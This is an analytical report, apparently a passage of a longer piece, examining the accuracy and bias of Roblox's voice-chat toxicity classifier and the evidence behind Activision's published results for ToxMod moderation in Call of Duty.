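The table applies these rates to the 10,000 requests that Roblox says its internal system handles per second at peak load. This assumes that each request is one English clip and that the internal system makes errors at the same rate as the open model.

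| Clips with a violation | Violations flagged | Violations missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (as in the test) | 210 | 100 | 97 | 68.5% |
| 1% | 68 | 32 | 99 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 3 | 100 | 6% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row because nearly all the clips in each row are harmless. An hour at this load would produce about 350,000 false alarms.

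The first row may be close to ordinary English voice chat. Roblox wrote that the test clips for version 2 resembled its voice traffic, and the English figures for that version also imply a base rate of 3%. But that rate covers everything Roblox forbids in voice chat, including swearing and flirting. Threats and racist abuse must be rarer, so a system that acted only on those would face a lower base rate. Roblox has not published separate error rates for them. It reports that it detected violations in 0.01% of all the content users uploaded in late 2024, but that figure also covers text, videos and 3D objects, so it is a poor guide to speech.

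In 2024, Roblox engineers cautioned that their classifier was more likely to produce false positives when it checked all voice chat than when it checked clips like those in abuse reports, where violations are common. On such clips, it scored over 0.95 out of 1 on a summary of precision across all levels of recall. The engineers used "conservative thresholds" for the automatic notices, so the real system probably produces fewer than 100 false alarms a second at peak and misses more than a third of violations.

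### Trading one error for the other

Roblox has not published how quickly recall falls as the threshold rises. Suppose a stricter threshold cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 40%. At a base rate of 1%, false alarms would fall from 99 to 10 a second and precision would rise to 80%, but the system would miss 60 violations a second instead of 32.

A company can also wait for repeated flags before it penalises anyone. If a player speaks 40 harmless clips in an evening, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, but the chance of two or more is only 6%. At a recall of 67.9%, the classifier would flag both of a player's two violations 46% of the time, and at least two of five violations 96% of the time. The rule therefore works well against persistent abusers, but somebody who makes one serious threat and then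 goes quiet escapes, which is a good reason to treat threats separately.

Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023), in *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, tested a detector called ToxBuster on typed chat from Ubisoft games. When it reviewed chat after matches, it identified 82.1% of the players whom others had reported for their messages, at a precision of 90%. This is a much better balance than Roblox's, but the task was easier because a match can provide many lines of evidence from the same player and the detector did not have to transcribe speech.

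A third method is to pass flagged clips to a second, slower model. ROOST, a nonprofit that distributes open safety tools, describes pairing fast, cheap models with others that reason about content. If 1% of clips contained violations, Roblox's classifier would flag 167 clips a second at peak, less than 2% of the total. If a second model dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real violations, precision would rise from 41% to 86%, while recall would fall from 68% to 61%. The second model could not recover violations that the first missed. It might also perform worse than assumed here, because models trained on similar labels tend to make similar mistakes.

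The extra delay would be tolerable. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) reports that a large language model takes 0.7 to 1.1 seconds to check a typed message over the internet, a small addition when the system already has to wait for the speaker to finish. Having people review every flag would be much harder. If each clip took 15 seconds to hear, 167 flags a second would require about 2,500 moderators listening at all times.

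### Unequal protection across languages

Roblox set a separate threshold for each language to keep the false positive rate at 1% in all of them. At those thresholds, recall ranged from 29.5% in Czech to 75.2% in Polish. The last two columns below come from applying the formula above to the published figures.

| Language | Recall | Published precision | Implied base rate in the test | Precision at a 3.1% base rate |
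|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% | 3.1% | 68.5% |
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% | 19.8% | 71% |
| Arabic | 30.2% | 79.5% | 11.4% | 49% |
| Czech | 29.5% | 67.1% | 6.5% | 49% |

Published precision is higher for Arabic than for English only because the Arabic test clips contained far more violations. If violations were as common in the Arabic clips as in the English ones, about half of the Arabic flags would be wrong.

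Recall matters more to the people the system is meant to protect. The classifier misses about 70 of every 100 violations in Arabic and 32 in English. Abusive Arabic speakers will therefore receive fewer automatic warnings that might change their behaviour. Roblox could catch more abuse by lowering the Arabic threshold, but until the model improves in Arabic, innocent Arabic speakers would then face more false alarms than English speakers do.

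The amount of training material available worldwide does not alone explain the gaps. Recall is 69.6% in Thai and 67.5% in Tagalog, about the same as in English, but 37.7% in Russian. Roblox has not published how many hours of audio it used for each language or how well its speech recogniser transcribed that audio. The test clips probably also differ between languages. Violations made up about a fifth of the Polish clips, which suggests that Roblox collected them differently from the English ones, and the Polish clips may have contained more obvious abuse.

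Comparing versions is just as difficult. Recall in English rose from 58.2% in version 2 to 67.9% in version 3, but published recall fell in the other seven languages that version 2 covered, including German, where it went from 74.1% to 67.4%. Yet Roblox reports a 14% relative improvement across these eight languages, weighted by use in voice chat. English may dominate the average. The tests may also have changed. The implied base rate for Portuguese fell from 9% to 3%, so Roblox evidently used different Portuguese clips, and version 3 also has to detect requests for personal information. The lower figures therefore aren't proof that the model got worse in German.

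Moderation can also protect some groups better than others within the same language. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a study of toxicity detection in text, accuracy ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the group targeted. Roblox does not publish accuracy by targeted group for voice.

### Banter, reclaimed slurs and quotations

Some errors arise because listeners disagree about whether speech is toxic. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, relabelled 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox, a public speech dataset. Three annotators judged each clip, and before any discussion all three agreed about toxicity in only 66% of cases. After reviewing the difficult clips together, they concluded that 40 were impossible to judge and could not agree on eight more.

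The annotators disagreed over several problems that live moderation also faces. In one clip the speaker called people "you fuckers", and the annotators could not tell whether it was a joke. In another the speaker used a racial slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. The annotators had been told not to guess the speaker's identity, so they could not decide whether the use was hostile. They also struggled to tell a speaker's own views from quotations, and labelled a recognisable Bible passage about killing wicked people as toxic. The clips lasted only two to eight seconds and often cut sentences off, so Roblox's 15-second window should remove some of this doubt, although it cannot show whether two players are friends.

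Annotators show similar disagreement about players' typed messages. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among Yang and colleagues' annotators was 0.54 for the shooter Rainbow Six Siege and 0.47 for the fighting game For Honor. When the researchers gave their model the earlier chat and information about who wrote each line, its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 77 to 83 for Rainbow Six Siege and from 82 to 85 for For Honor. It hardly changed for Dota 2, where the original annotation had merged consecutive messages and the data lacked private team chat. Context can therefore reduce errors, but Roblox's open classifier scores each clip without the preceding conversation.

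Game slang is a problem for models trained on other material. In the same study, Perspective API, a toxicity detector for online comments, caught only 24% of the toxic chat in Rainbow Six Siege and 1% in Dota 2. Roblox avoids much of this by training on its own voice chat.

Swearing can cause false alarms in a game where players accept it. Hi-Rez, the studio behind the shooter Rogue Company, at first let profanity count towards the toxicity score in Safe Voice, a voice moderation tool from the software company Unity. In Unity's *Taking aim at disruptive behavior in Rogue Company*, the studio says that false positives lead to appeals and more work for its staff. Hi-Rez later adjusted the filters to suit its game.

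At the 2025 Game Developers Conference, Roblox's Hannes Heikinheimo said that human moderators still did better than machines on borderline cases and on rare kinds of abuse with little training data, PC Gamer reported. He said machines were more consistent on clear violations because they do not get tired or angry. This fits with Roblox's claim that its classifier is more accurate than human moderators overall. Most clips are clear, so a model can do better on average and still do worse on the few that players are likely to appeal.

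### Who gets the false alarms

A false positive rate of 1% is an average, and the rate may be much higher for some speakers. The best evidence on dialect comes from text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research from 2019 in which models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. When annotators learned a tweet's likely dialect, they were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the labels. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also found racial bias in 2019, in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

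In speech, there is also a risk that a recogniser will mishear an accent and transcribe an abusive word that nobody said. Bell and colleagues cite studies that found accent bias in speech recognition, and bias by accent, age and nationality in the general-purpose speech models that developers use to build detectors. Roblox's classifier does not transcribe live speech, but most of its training labels came from transcripts, so it could have learned the recogniser's errors and any bias in the text filter. Human labellers may correct these errors or introduce others. One study reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

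Repeated errors of this kind would undermine the two-flag rule. If a player's accent raises the false positive rate from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least two false alarms over 40 harmless clips rises from 6% to 60%.

In January 2026, a user complained on Roblox's developer forum that an ordinary conversation containing the words "potato chips" could lead to several warnings and then a ban from voice chat, with no reason given for the ban (*Voice chat moderation AI frequently hallucinates, resulting in a false ban*, 2026). Roblox replied that it had been unable to reproduce the problem with that phrase. The complaint doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it illustrates why a player needs to know which clip led to a penalty.

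Children's voices matter particularly for Roblox because many of its users are young. Training on the platform's own conversations should help, since these presumably include many young speakers. But Roblox breaks down its published results only by language, so the error rates for children and for particular accents are unknown. The speaker's sex seems less important, at least for transcription. *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark of models that process audio, found no statistically significant difference between male and female speakers for most models, and the few differences did not all favour the same sex.

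Background noise affects some models much more than others. In *AHELM*'s tests with audiobook recordings, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 3.9% of words wrong both with and without added noise. The error rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio (October 2024 version) rose from 11% without noise to 82% with it, while dedicated speech recognisers stayed at about 5%. These tests measured only transcription, and a noisy recording could still contain enough clear speech to identify an insult. Roblox's published evaluation leaves out the "disruptive audio" category, so it does not measure how well the classifier handles noise that is itself the offence.

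The topic of a conversation can also trigger false alarms. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial text moderation services, found that most minority groups received higher hate-speech scores than dominant groups. The bias was strongest and most consistent for LGBTQIA+ people, but small for some other groups. If a voice classifier learned from a text filter with the same bias, it may be more likely to flag a player who mentions being gay than one who mentions being straight. Bell and colleagues found a related problem in speech, where two of their four detectors flagged harmless clips more often when the speaker mentioned a social group.

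### Whether tone helps

Some dangerous remarks contain no abusive words or hostile tone. ROOST gives the example "What school do you go to", which may be a stranger's attempt to get a child's personal information. Roblox's third version has a category for such requests, but grooming can develop over weeks without any single remark that would justify action. Roblox offers another tool for this, Sentinel, which adds up weak signals across a user's recent messages and refers suspicious patterns to investigators.

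In other cases, the meaning depends on tone, as when "Nice shot" is said as praise or as mockery. *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (2025) measured how much information recordings and transcripts carry about three features of an utterance. For two of them, the audio carried roughly ten times as much as the text of a single sentence, and for the third, 2.4 times as much. A detector benefits only if it learns to use this information. Comparisons so far suggest that the gain is usually modest, and greatest when the model has both the sound and the words.

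In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of more than 32,000 English clips, including 6,728 in which only the delivery was toxic. Two general-purpose audio models, GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly classified only 27% and 53% of the clips in the sarcasm category, compared with 81% for the researchers' own detector, ToxiAlert. Both general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no special training for the task, so newer ones may do much better.

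ToxiAlert's accuracy on tone alone is high, at 92% for sarcasm and 98% for sexual content. But the researchers made many of the tone-only clips by having a speech generator read harmless sentences, written by a language model, in chosen characters' voices. ToxiAlert trained on clips from the same source, so it may have learned features of the synthetic voices that real players' voices lack. On a separate dataset, a version of the detector recognised 81% of toxic clips, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and harmless clips, was only 72%, so it wrongly flagged about 36% of harmless clips. That rate is too high for a live service, though the labels in this second dataset were based on text alone, so some clips labelled harmless may have been hostile in tone.

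*ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared sound and words more directly, using Mandarin recordings from the web. A classifier based on transcripts had an F1 of 57.5. Two based on audio scored 54.0 and 60.9, so the choice of audio model mattered more than the choice between sound and text. A classifier using emotion alone scored 48.0, and the best combination of audio, transcript and emotion reached 64.2. The researchers selected nearly all the clips with a text classifier, which would have excluded most abuse in polite words, so tone could help more in unfiltered speech.

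That selection also shows that text filters can raise many false alarms. The researchers used a text classifier to narrow 770,000 clips to about 52,000 likely violations, keeping only those with a toxicity score above 0.75 out of 1. Human listeners judged only 16,727 of the clips in the final dataset toxic, so about two-thirds of the selected clips were false alarms.

*AHELM* also found an advantage for audio, with some exceptions. In its test of toxicity detection across 29 languages, two versions of GPT-4o Audio averaged 86% accuracy, while GPT-4o using transcripts from the best of three speech recognisers averaged 79%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also processed the audio directly but averaged only 74%. These averages are unreliable because some languages seem to have contributed fewer than ten clips, though English and Spanish had many more. In English, the newer version of GPT-4o Audio scored 70%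 and the best transcript system 64%, but in Spanish both scored about 69%. On a yes-or-no test of sarcasm in sitcoms, the best audio model got 66% right and the best transcript system 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

A smaller study, described in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), reported 92% accuracy using voice and text together, compared with 86% to 88% using text alone. It did not separately test the examples in which tone changed the meaning, so the improvement may have come from something other than tone.

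Bell and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison, because they ran the MuTox detector both with and without access to the audio. Both versions had been trained on speech and text. With the audio, the detector produced fewer false alarms on clips that mentioned women, Muslims or Black people, and none on the clips that annotators could not settle. But it also had the lowest F1 of the four detectors in the study, even though its precision was markedly higher than that of the transcript-only version, so it must have missed more abuse than that version did. Detoxify, a text-only detector, also produced no false alarms on the ambiguous clips. The study is independent of Roblox, but three of its authors helped create MuTox, and it did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

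The annotators corrected errors in 21% of the automatic transcripts, but this had little or no effect on false alarms in clips that mentioned social groups, so the bias came mainly from the classifiers rather than from the transcription.

In 2024 Roblox called its compact audio model "equally accurate" to its transcription pipeline, as one would expect of a model trained on the pipeline's labels. The human labels used for version 3 gave the model a better chance to learn from tone, but Roblox has not published a test showing how much it gained from tone and how much from words.

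## Call of Duty's voice moderation and the evidence for it

Activision publishes Call of Duty, a series of military shooters whose players often share a voice channel with strangers. Since August 2023 it has moderated that channel with ToxMod, a detection system from Modulate, a start-up in Boston. ToxMod runs a test that needs little computing power on all the speech it monitors and more demanding tests only on suspicious clips, whereas Roblox runs one small classifier on every clip. Activision and Modulate have published results periodically since then, beginning with a trial that had a control group.

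### From live speech to the moderators' queue

Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation*, a case study of the work with Activision, divides the process into three stages.

1. In triage, ToxMod scans conversations in real time for signs of trouble. Mike Pappas, Modulate's chief executive, gave Olaizola Rosenblat some examples: a player shouts or cries, somebody goes unusually quiet, or an adult stranger draws a child into a one-to-one conversation.
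2. In analysis, slower models examine the suspicious clips. Pappas, in *Challenges inhibiting platforms from effective moderation*, a set of slides, lists four inputs: the transcript, the tone of voice, the rest of the conversation and the relationship between the players.
3. In escalation, ToxMod ranks the remaining cases by severity under Call of Duty's code of conduct and passes them to Activision.

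Pappas illustrates the second stage with a player who blames a teammate for losing the game. The words could be ordinary banter, but the player is shouting, and the teammate asks the player to stop yelling. A classifier that scores each clip alone would miss that reply. Many of the VR users Blackwell and colleagues interviewed would have treated it as the point where banter becomes harassment.

Accounts differ on whether ToxMod uses transcripts. Olaizola Rosenblat describes it as analysing sound directly instead of transcribing it. Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2025), in *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary*, include transcribed content, volume, emotion and intention among ToxMod's inputs. Both descriptions can be right if ToxMod uses sound for triage and transcribes only at the analysis stage. According to Morrier and colleagues, the models sort toxic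 content into six categories: violent speech, adult language, sexual vulgarity, "audio assaults" and two kinds of hate speech, cultural and sexual.

The analysis stage cannot recover violations that triage misses, and neither company has published the recall of either stage. Pappas claims that more than 98% of the cases ToxMod passes on are actionable. That figure measures precision and is plausible for a system that escalates only severe and clear cases, but it doesn't show how many calmly spoken threats triage misses.

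The companies have not published the time between a remark and a penalty either. Activision said in October 2024 that research by the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had helped it act faster, but gave no number. It is also unclear how often a person approves a penalty before it takes effect.

### Why Modulate does not transcribe everything

Pappas puts the price of transcription at $0.40 per hour of audio and the volume of chat on the largest platforms at 100 million hours a month. Transcribing all of it would cost $40 million a month, or $480 million a year, which he rounds to half a billion. At that price, transcribing Roblox's 1.1 million hours a day would cost about $160 million a year.

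If triage passed on 2% of the 100 million hours, transcribing that share would cost $9.6 million a year. Triage would still have to process everything, so its price matters more. At one cent an hour it would add $12 million a year, and at ten cents $120 million. Modulate has not published the share that triage passes on or the price of triage. Pappas's slides rely on surveys from 2022 or earlier, and speech recognisers have improved since then, so full transcription is probably cheaper now. His second argument doesn't depend on price, since even a free transcript leaves out emotion and rhythm. Monitoring only some players would also save money, and *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025) studies that approach.

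Pappas also argues that moderation pays for itself. In GamesIndustry.biz's *Modulate*, he imagines a game with a million monthly players that pays $10,000 a month for ToxMod. That sum would buy only a minute and a half of transcription per player at $0.40 an hour. He estimates that at least 100,000 players leave each month, and if each is worth $1 a month, the studio loses $100,000. ToxMod would cover its fee by preventing a tenth of those departures, though many of them surely have nothing to do with abuse.

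### From North America to five continents

Activision began testing voice moderation in North America on 30 August 2023, in English only, in Modern Warfare II and the free game Warzone. On 10 November, with the release of Modern Warfare III, it extended the system to the rest of the world except the Asia-Pacific region, according to Activision's *Call of Duty Takes Aim at Voice Chat Toxicity* (2023). Activision says it added Spanish and Portuguese at the same launch, but Morrier and colleagues, who studied the game's first month, write that ToxMod supported only English during that time.

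Voice moderation expanded to French and German with the release of Black Ops 6 on 25 October 2024. By then, Activision's filter for typed chat covered 20 languages. In November 2025, Activision's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) announced that voice moderation would soon add Italian and expand to Australia and New Zealand, around the release of Black Ops 7. The planned coverage then included six languages on five continents, but no Asian countries or languages. According to Modulate, ToxMod was running on a newer voice model called Velma by the winter of 2025–26.

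### The published results

Four of the results in the table below measure exposure, the number or share of players who were present when flagged speech occurred. The number of players exposed can be many times the number of offenders, because one player's remark can reach a whole team. The first results came from Modulate (2024) and the January and October 2024 editions of Activision's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report*. The latest come from Activision's September 2026 *Player Trust & Positive Play* report, as described in Kicevski (2026), *Call of Duty Reports About 40% Less Harmful Voice Chat Exposure*.

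| Date of results | Measure | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, from August 2023 | 25% less exposure | Modern Warfare II and Warzone, North America | Modulate |
| Trial, from August 2023 | 28% higher retention | Moderated and unmoderated settings | Olaizola Rosenblat |
| January 2024 | About 50% fewer players exposed to severe abuse | Since the launch of Modern Warfare III | Activision |
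| January 2024 | 8% fewer repeat offenders | Month over month | Activision |
| October 2024 | 43% less exposure | Since January 2024 | Activision |
| October 2024 | 67% fewer repeat offenders | Since a change in enforcement in June 2024 | Activision |
| November 2025 | Over 8 million warnings and 8.3 million enforcements | Totals since the launch of Black Ops 6, including typed chat and usernames | Activision |
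| November 2025 | Repeat offences down 43% (Black Ops 6) and 38% (Warzone) | Since December 2024 | Activision |
| September 2026 | About 40% less exposure, 50% fewer offenders, 16% fewer repeat offenders | Six months of Black Ops 7 and Warzone against comparable periods of Black Ops 6 and Warzone | Kicevski |

The falls in exposure of 50%, 43% and 40% can't be combined into a total decline of 83% since 2023, because the January 2024 figure covers only "severe" abuse, the October figure covers all disruptive voice chat, and the 2026 figure compares different games. The 16 million warnings and enforcements don't show that abuse has declined either, since that total rises when players behave worse, when detection improves and when Activision covers more languages.

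Accounts of the 2026 results also differ on what fell by 40%. Kicevski describes a fall in exposure, while GamerHeadlines' *Activision* (2026) describes a fall in harmful voice interactions. If one insult reaches five players instead of ten, exposure halves but the number of interactions stays the same. "Exposure" is probably right, because Kicevski describes the comparison more fully.

The 16% figure for repeat offenders can be read in two ways. If the number of repeat offenders fell by only 16% while the number of all offenders fell by 50%, repeat offenders would now make up a share of the total about 1.7 times as large as before, and the system would have deterred occasional offenders much more than persistent ones. If the share of offenders who repeat fell by 16%, the number of repeat offenders fell by 58%, and the system would have deterred persistent offenders more than occasional ones.

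### Which result belongs to the 2023 trial

Published accounts of the North American trial variously report that exposure fell by 25%, by 25% to 33%, or by about 50%. The 25% figure comes from Modulate's June 2024 summary, which gives it for Modern Warfare II and Warzone, the two games in the trial. Modulate gives the 50% figure for Modern Warfare III, as Activision had in January.

Later accounts give the higher figures for the trial. In the body of her case study, Olaizola Rosenblat gives 25% to 33% for a two-month trial, in a passage based largely on her interview with Pappas, but cites no document for the 33%. In the synopsis, she dates the 50% figure to between late August and October 2023, citing the case study by Modulate and Activision. That period ended before Modern Warfare III came out, and later in her case study she attributes the 50% to that game. GamesBeat's *How ToxMod's AI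 impacted toxicity in Call of Duty voice chat* reverses the two figures, giving 50% for the trial and 25% for Modern Warfare III.

The best-supported figure for the trial is therefore 25%. Mistakenly attributing the 50% figure to the trial makes it seem more credible than it is, because the trial had a control group, while Modern Warfare III had moderation from its first day.

### Other explanations for the falls

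Since no unmoderated version of Modern Warfare III existed, the 50% figure presumably comes from comparing its first weeks with later ones. Morrier and colleagues warn that a game's first month is unusual. New players arrive and take time to learn its culture, and activity peaks around the holidays. These changes could increase or reduce abuse.

A fault in the records could also have produced much of the fall. From 17 November 2023, a week after launch, the data no longer showed who had been present for many flagged remarks. In the matches that Morrier and colleagues studied, this information was missing for 35% to 65% of flagged remarks on most days until their data ended on 10 December. Anyone who counted only the players recorded as exposed to flagged remarks could have found a fall of about half even if behaviour had not changed. The companies have not explained how they calculated the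 50% or whether they allowed for the fault.

The 2026 comparison has a different problem because exposure could have fallen without any change in what people said. Black Ops 7 launched with a new setting that lets players control in one place who can talk to them, and exposure would fall if more players used it to turn off public voice chat. It would also fall if Black Ops 7 had fewer players than Black Ops 6, unless Activision calculated its figures per player or per hour of speech. But extending moderation to Italian and to Australia and New Zealand would tend to raise the number of offenders detected, so a real improvement could be larger than the published one.

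In all of this evidence, the system meant to reduce abuse also measures it. If players learn to avoid the signals it detects and its recall drops from 70% to 50%, measured abuse would fall by 29% with no change in real abuse. Pappas argues that voice is hard to disguise, because listeners can't understand an insult once the speaker distorts it. But he also says that people were so blatant in voice chat because nobody had been moderating it, and moderation removes that reason. Model updates and threshold changes can also shift the count.

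The companies' own data give very different rates of exposure to severe harassment. According to Modulate, at least 25% of Modern Warfare II players in the trial's control group encountered severe sexual or racial harassment. For Modern Warfare III, *Uncovering the Effect of Toxicity on Player Engagement and its Propagation* (2024), an earlier version of Morrier and colleagues' study, puts the probability of exposure below 0.1% per match. Even if that limit applied separately to teammates and opponents, for a total of 0.2%, a player would need 144 matches to have a 25% chance of exposure. The average player in the data appeared in 12.4 matches, which gives a 2.5% chance. Missing records, unmonitored matches and differences between the games may explain part of this tenfold gap, and a different threshold for "severe" may explain the rest.

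Muting also lowers the figures for repeat offenders directly, because a muted player cannot commit another voice offence. Activision mutes offenders in voice chat and further restricts those who reoffend. Harsher or longer mutes therefore lower the count even if nobody's attitude changes, as a longer suspension did in Roblox's experiments. Other offenders may leave the game or move to a private channel that ToxMod does not monitor. Their former targets still benefit, but the lower figures do not show that the offenders have reformed.

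In August 2023 Activision said that 20% of players did not reoffend after a first warning. By July 2024 it was reporting that 80% of players penalised for voice chat had not reoffended. The two figures are not comparable, because the first predates ToxMod and concerns warnings. "Did not reoffend" also means only that the system did not detect another offence. If 100 penalised players each offended once more, and the system monitored half of their matches and flagged half of the offences in those, it would catch 25 players. The other 75 would be counted as not having reoffended.

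Activision's only measure from outside its moderation system is a count of public comments. Social media mentions of disruptive play fell by 46% in early 2025 compared with the previous five months. Those months included the launch of Black Ops 6, when people were probably talking more about the game in general.

### The 28% retention claim

The claim that moderation keeps players in the game has better support than most of these figures because it is based on a comparison with a control group. Modulate reports that proactive action against offenders raised the number of active players in Modern Warfare II, and that the gap between the groups was larger after seven days than after three, and larger still after 21. GamesIndustry.biz reports a 6.3% increase after three days for a game it does not name. If that game was Modern Warfare II, the 28% in Olaizola Rosenblat's case study may be the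 gap after 21 days.

A 28% increase is relative, so the absolute increase depends on how many players in the control group were still active. If 250 of 1,000 were, 320 of 1,000 would be active in the treatment group, an increase of seven percentage points. The companies have not published the underlying numbers, the margin of error or how they assigned players to the groups. If they assigned players at random and counted everyone, including those they penalised, the comparison would be good evidence that moderation caused the difference. If they compared people who happened to play in moderated lobbies with people who did not, the groups may have differed from the start. Warzone was also in the trial, but Modulate mentions the effect on activity only for Modern Warfare II, which was in its last months before its successor came out.

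The reported 28% rise in active players is surprisingly large. According to Modulate, 25% of players were exposed without moderation, and moderation reduced exposure by 25%. If exposure means the share of players affected, moderation spared about six players in every 100. Even if all six stayed only because of moderation, a 28% rise would be possible only if no more than about 22 in 100 of the control group remained active. Moderation could have helped in other ways, such as by sparing some players repeat incidents or reducing milder abuse that the exposure figure leaves out. As it stands, the claim shows that Activision had a commercial reason to continue, but it is not a reliable estimate of what another game would gain.

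### What players do not report

ToxMod's clearest advantage over the older system is that it does not depend on player reports. Activision found in January 2024 that players had reported only one in five of the incidents its voice moderation detected. Modulate found that only about 23% of player reports contained actionable evidence of a violation.

These figures suggest how inefficient a report queue is. Suppose ToxMod detects 1,000 violations and players report 200 of them, once each. If 23% of reports are actionable, moderators have to review about 870 reports to find those 200. If Pappas's 98% is right, a ToxMod queue of about 1,020 cases would contain all 1,000. This calculation favours ToxMod because it ignores violations that players report and ToxMod misses. A report may also concern something that moderators cannot prove from the audio.

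Players have reasons not to report. *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback* (2026) reviews earlier research in which players doubted that reports did any good, because they did not always see offenders punished or behaviour improve. Players also apply different standards when reporting, and some report people who have done nothing wrong. Activision added a rule against malicious reporting in 2023. In November 2025 it announced that players would soon get a confirmation when they file a report and another notice once Activision has processed it.

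Caltech's collaboration with Activision began in December 2022 as a two-year project (Velasco, 2022, *Caltech and Activision Publishing Team Up to Combat Bad Behavior Online*). It has also examined moderation from the company's side. According to Activision's research site, a 2024 study used Modern Warfare II data and feedback from people involved in moderation to identify six challenges. Earlier work had overlooked two of them: handling huge volumes of data in which violations are rare, and protecting the comfort of human moderators.

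### How toxic speech spreads

If abuse leads other players to join in, stopping one offender prevents more than one offence. In *Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games*, Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2024) tested whether abuse spreads this way, using ToxMod's data on almost two million Warzone players from September and October 2023. ToxMod flagged the average player in about one match in 400.

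Teammates who are toxic together do not prove contagion. Both may be reacting to the same opponent, they may have teamed up because they enjoy the same jokes, and each influences the other. For pairs, the researchers describe player j's behaviour in match i as

Yᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βYᵢₖ + εᵢⱼ,

where Yᵢⱼ is 1 if ToxMod flagged player j and 0 if it did not, Yᵢₖ is the same for teammate k, αⱼ is player j's usual tendency, and εᵢⱼ covers everything else. They wanted to know β, the effect of the teammate's toxic speech.

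To isolate a toxic teammate's effect on a player, the researchers used each teammate's record in matches with other people, which cannot reflect anything that happened in the current match. If ToxMod flagged teammate A in 10% more of those matches than teammate B, the study estimates that A would be 2.2 percentage points more likely than B to be toxic when paired with player j, and that j would be about 0.16 points more likely to be toxic with A than with B. Dividing 0.16 by 2.2 gives β, about 0.074, which means that a toxic teammate raises a player's own probability of toxic speech by about 7.4 percentage points.

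Across all team sizes, the increase was 7.6 percentage points when every teammate was toxic, or 30 times the average rate. The multiple is large because the average is very low, and about 92% of players in that situation still said nothing that ToxMod flagged. For pairs of strangers whom the game had matched automatically, the increase was 2.9 percentage points, or 29 times their lower average.

The method assumes that a teammate's record affects the player only through flagged speech, but people with bad records may also sabotage the team, quit early or make hostile remarks that ToxMod misses. Any of these could provoke a player, and the estimate would then overstate the effect of flagged speech. The study also counts players who had turned voice chat off as if they could hear it, which lowers the estimate.

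### How it affects play

The later study applied a similar method to Modern Warfare III, with 4.5 million players and 4.2 million matches from the game's first month. It drew on records of who was present, and measured how long players took to start another match. The 2024 version gives these estimates for exposure to one toxic player:

| Source of the toxic speech | Added time before the next match | Added probability of toxic speech |
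|---|---|---|
| Opponent, after a loss | 61 hours | 13.8 points |
| Opponent, after a win | 24 hours | 5.5 points |
| Teammate from another party, after a loss | 18 hours | 2.1 points |
| Teammate from another party, after a win | 23 hours | 1.6 points |
| Teammate from the same party | No clear delay | 60 to 69 points |

A party is a group of players who chose to play together. The delays are averages, and most exposed players probably did not wait 61 hours. If one in ten stayed away for an extra 25 days and the others returned as usual, the average would rise by 60 hours. The measure also combines two decisions, whether to stop for the day and when to come back. It does not show how many players quit for good.

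Because exposure was so rare, these large effects are small when averaged across the whole game. An added 61 hours in fewer than 0.1% of matches averages less than four minutes per player per match. The study supports the idea that abuse drives players away, but its results make it harder to explain a 28% gain in retention by severe abuse alone.

The results for parties raise doubts about what the exposure figures count. When one person in a group of friends used toxic language, the others very often did too, and they showed no clear reluctance to play again. Some of this is probably banter that ToxMod flagged. Some may be friends abusing outsiders together, in which case the party's delay figures understate the harm to everyone else. The value of a fall in exposure therefore depends on whether it spared strangers or interrupted friends.

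In *CalTech x Activision Research*, an article on Modulate's site, Mark F. (2025) advises studios to focus moderation on opponents after a loss if they want to keep players, and on parties if they want to stop abuse from spreading. The 2024 version of the study gives the same priorities, but also recommends moving resources away from settings where players enjoy the behaviour. The two recommendations conflict for the many parties whose members enjoy it.

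Activision funded the study and employed one of its three authors, and outsiders need permission to get the data. The journal version, published in *PLOS ONE* in June 2025, confirms that exposure affects engagement and players' own speech.

### What a randomised test would look like

For ethical and practical reasons, Morrier and colleagues rule out an experiment that randomly exposes people to abuse. But Activision could randomise the moderation instead. It has launched the system region by region and language by language, so it could choose the order of further launches at random. It could do this in Asia, which the announced coverage leaves out.

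Assigning individual players to treatment and control groups would not work well, because they meet in the same matches. When Activision mutes an offender in the treatment group, players in the control group no longer hear that person either, so the difference between the groups shrinks. Assigning whole communities that rarely play together, such as countries or server regions, would work better. Turning moderation on and off in alternate weeks would provide more units to compare, but a mute from one week could still protect players in the next. Moderators should act on threats of violence and dangers to children in both groups.

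A test should not rely on ToxMod's flags alone to measure its outcome. People who do not know which group a recording came from could label a random sample, but abuse is so rare that the sample would have to be very large. If one player in 400 is toxic in a given match, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall would need recordings of about 88,000 players in each group. A survey would need far fewer players. If 25% of players in the control group had met severe harassment, about 700 answers from each group would be enough to detect the same relative fall. Both estimates apply only if players' outcomes are independent, so a test that assigned whole communities to each group would need more players.

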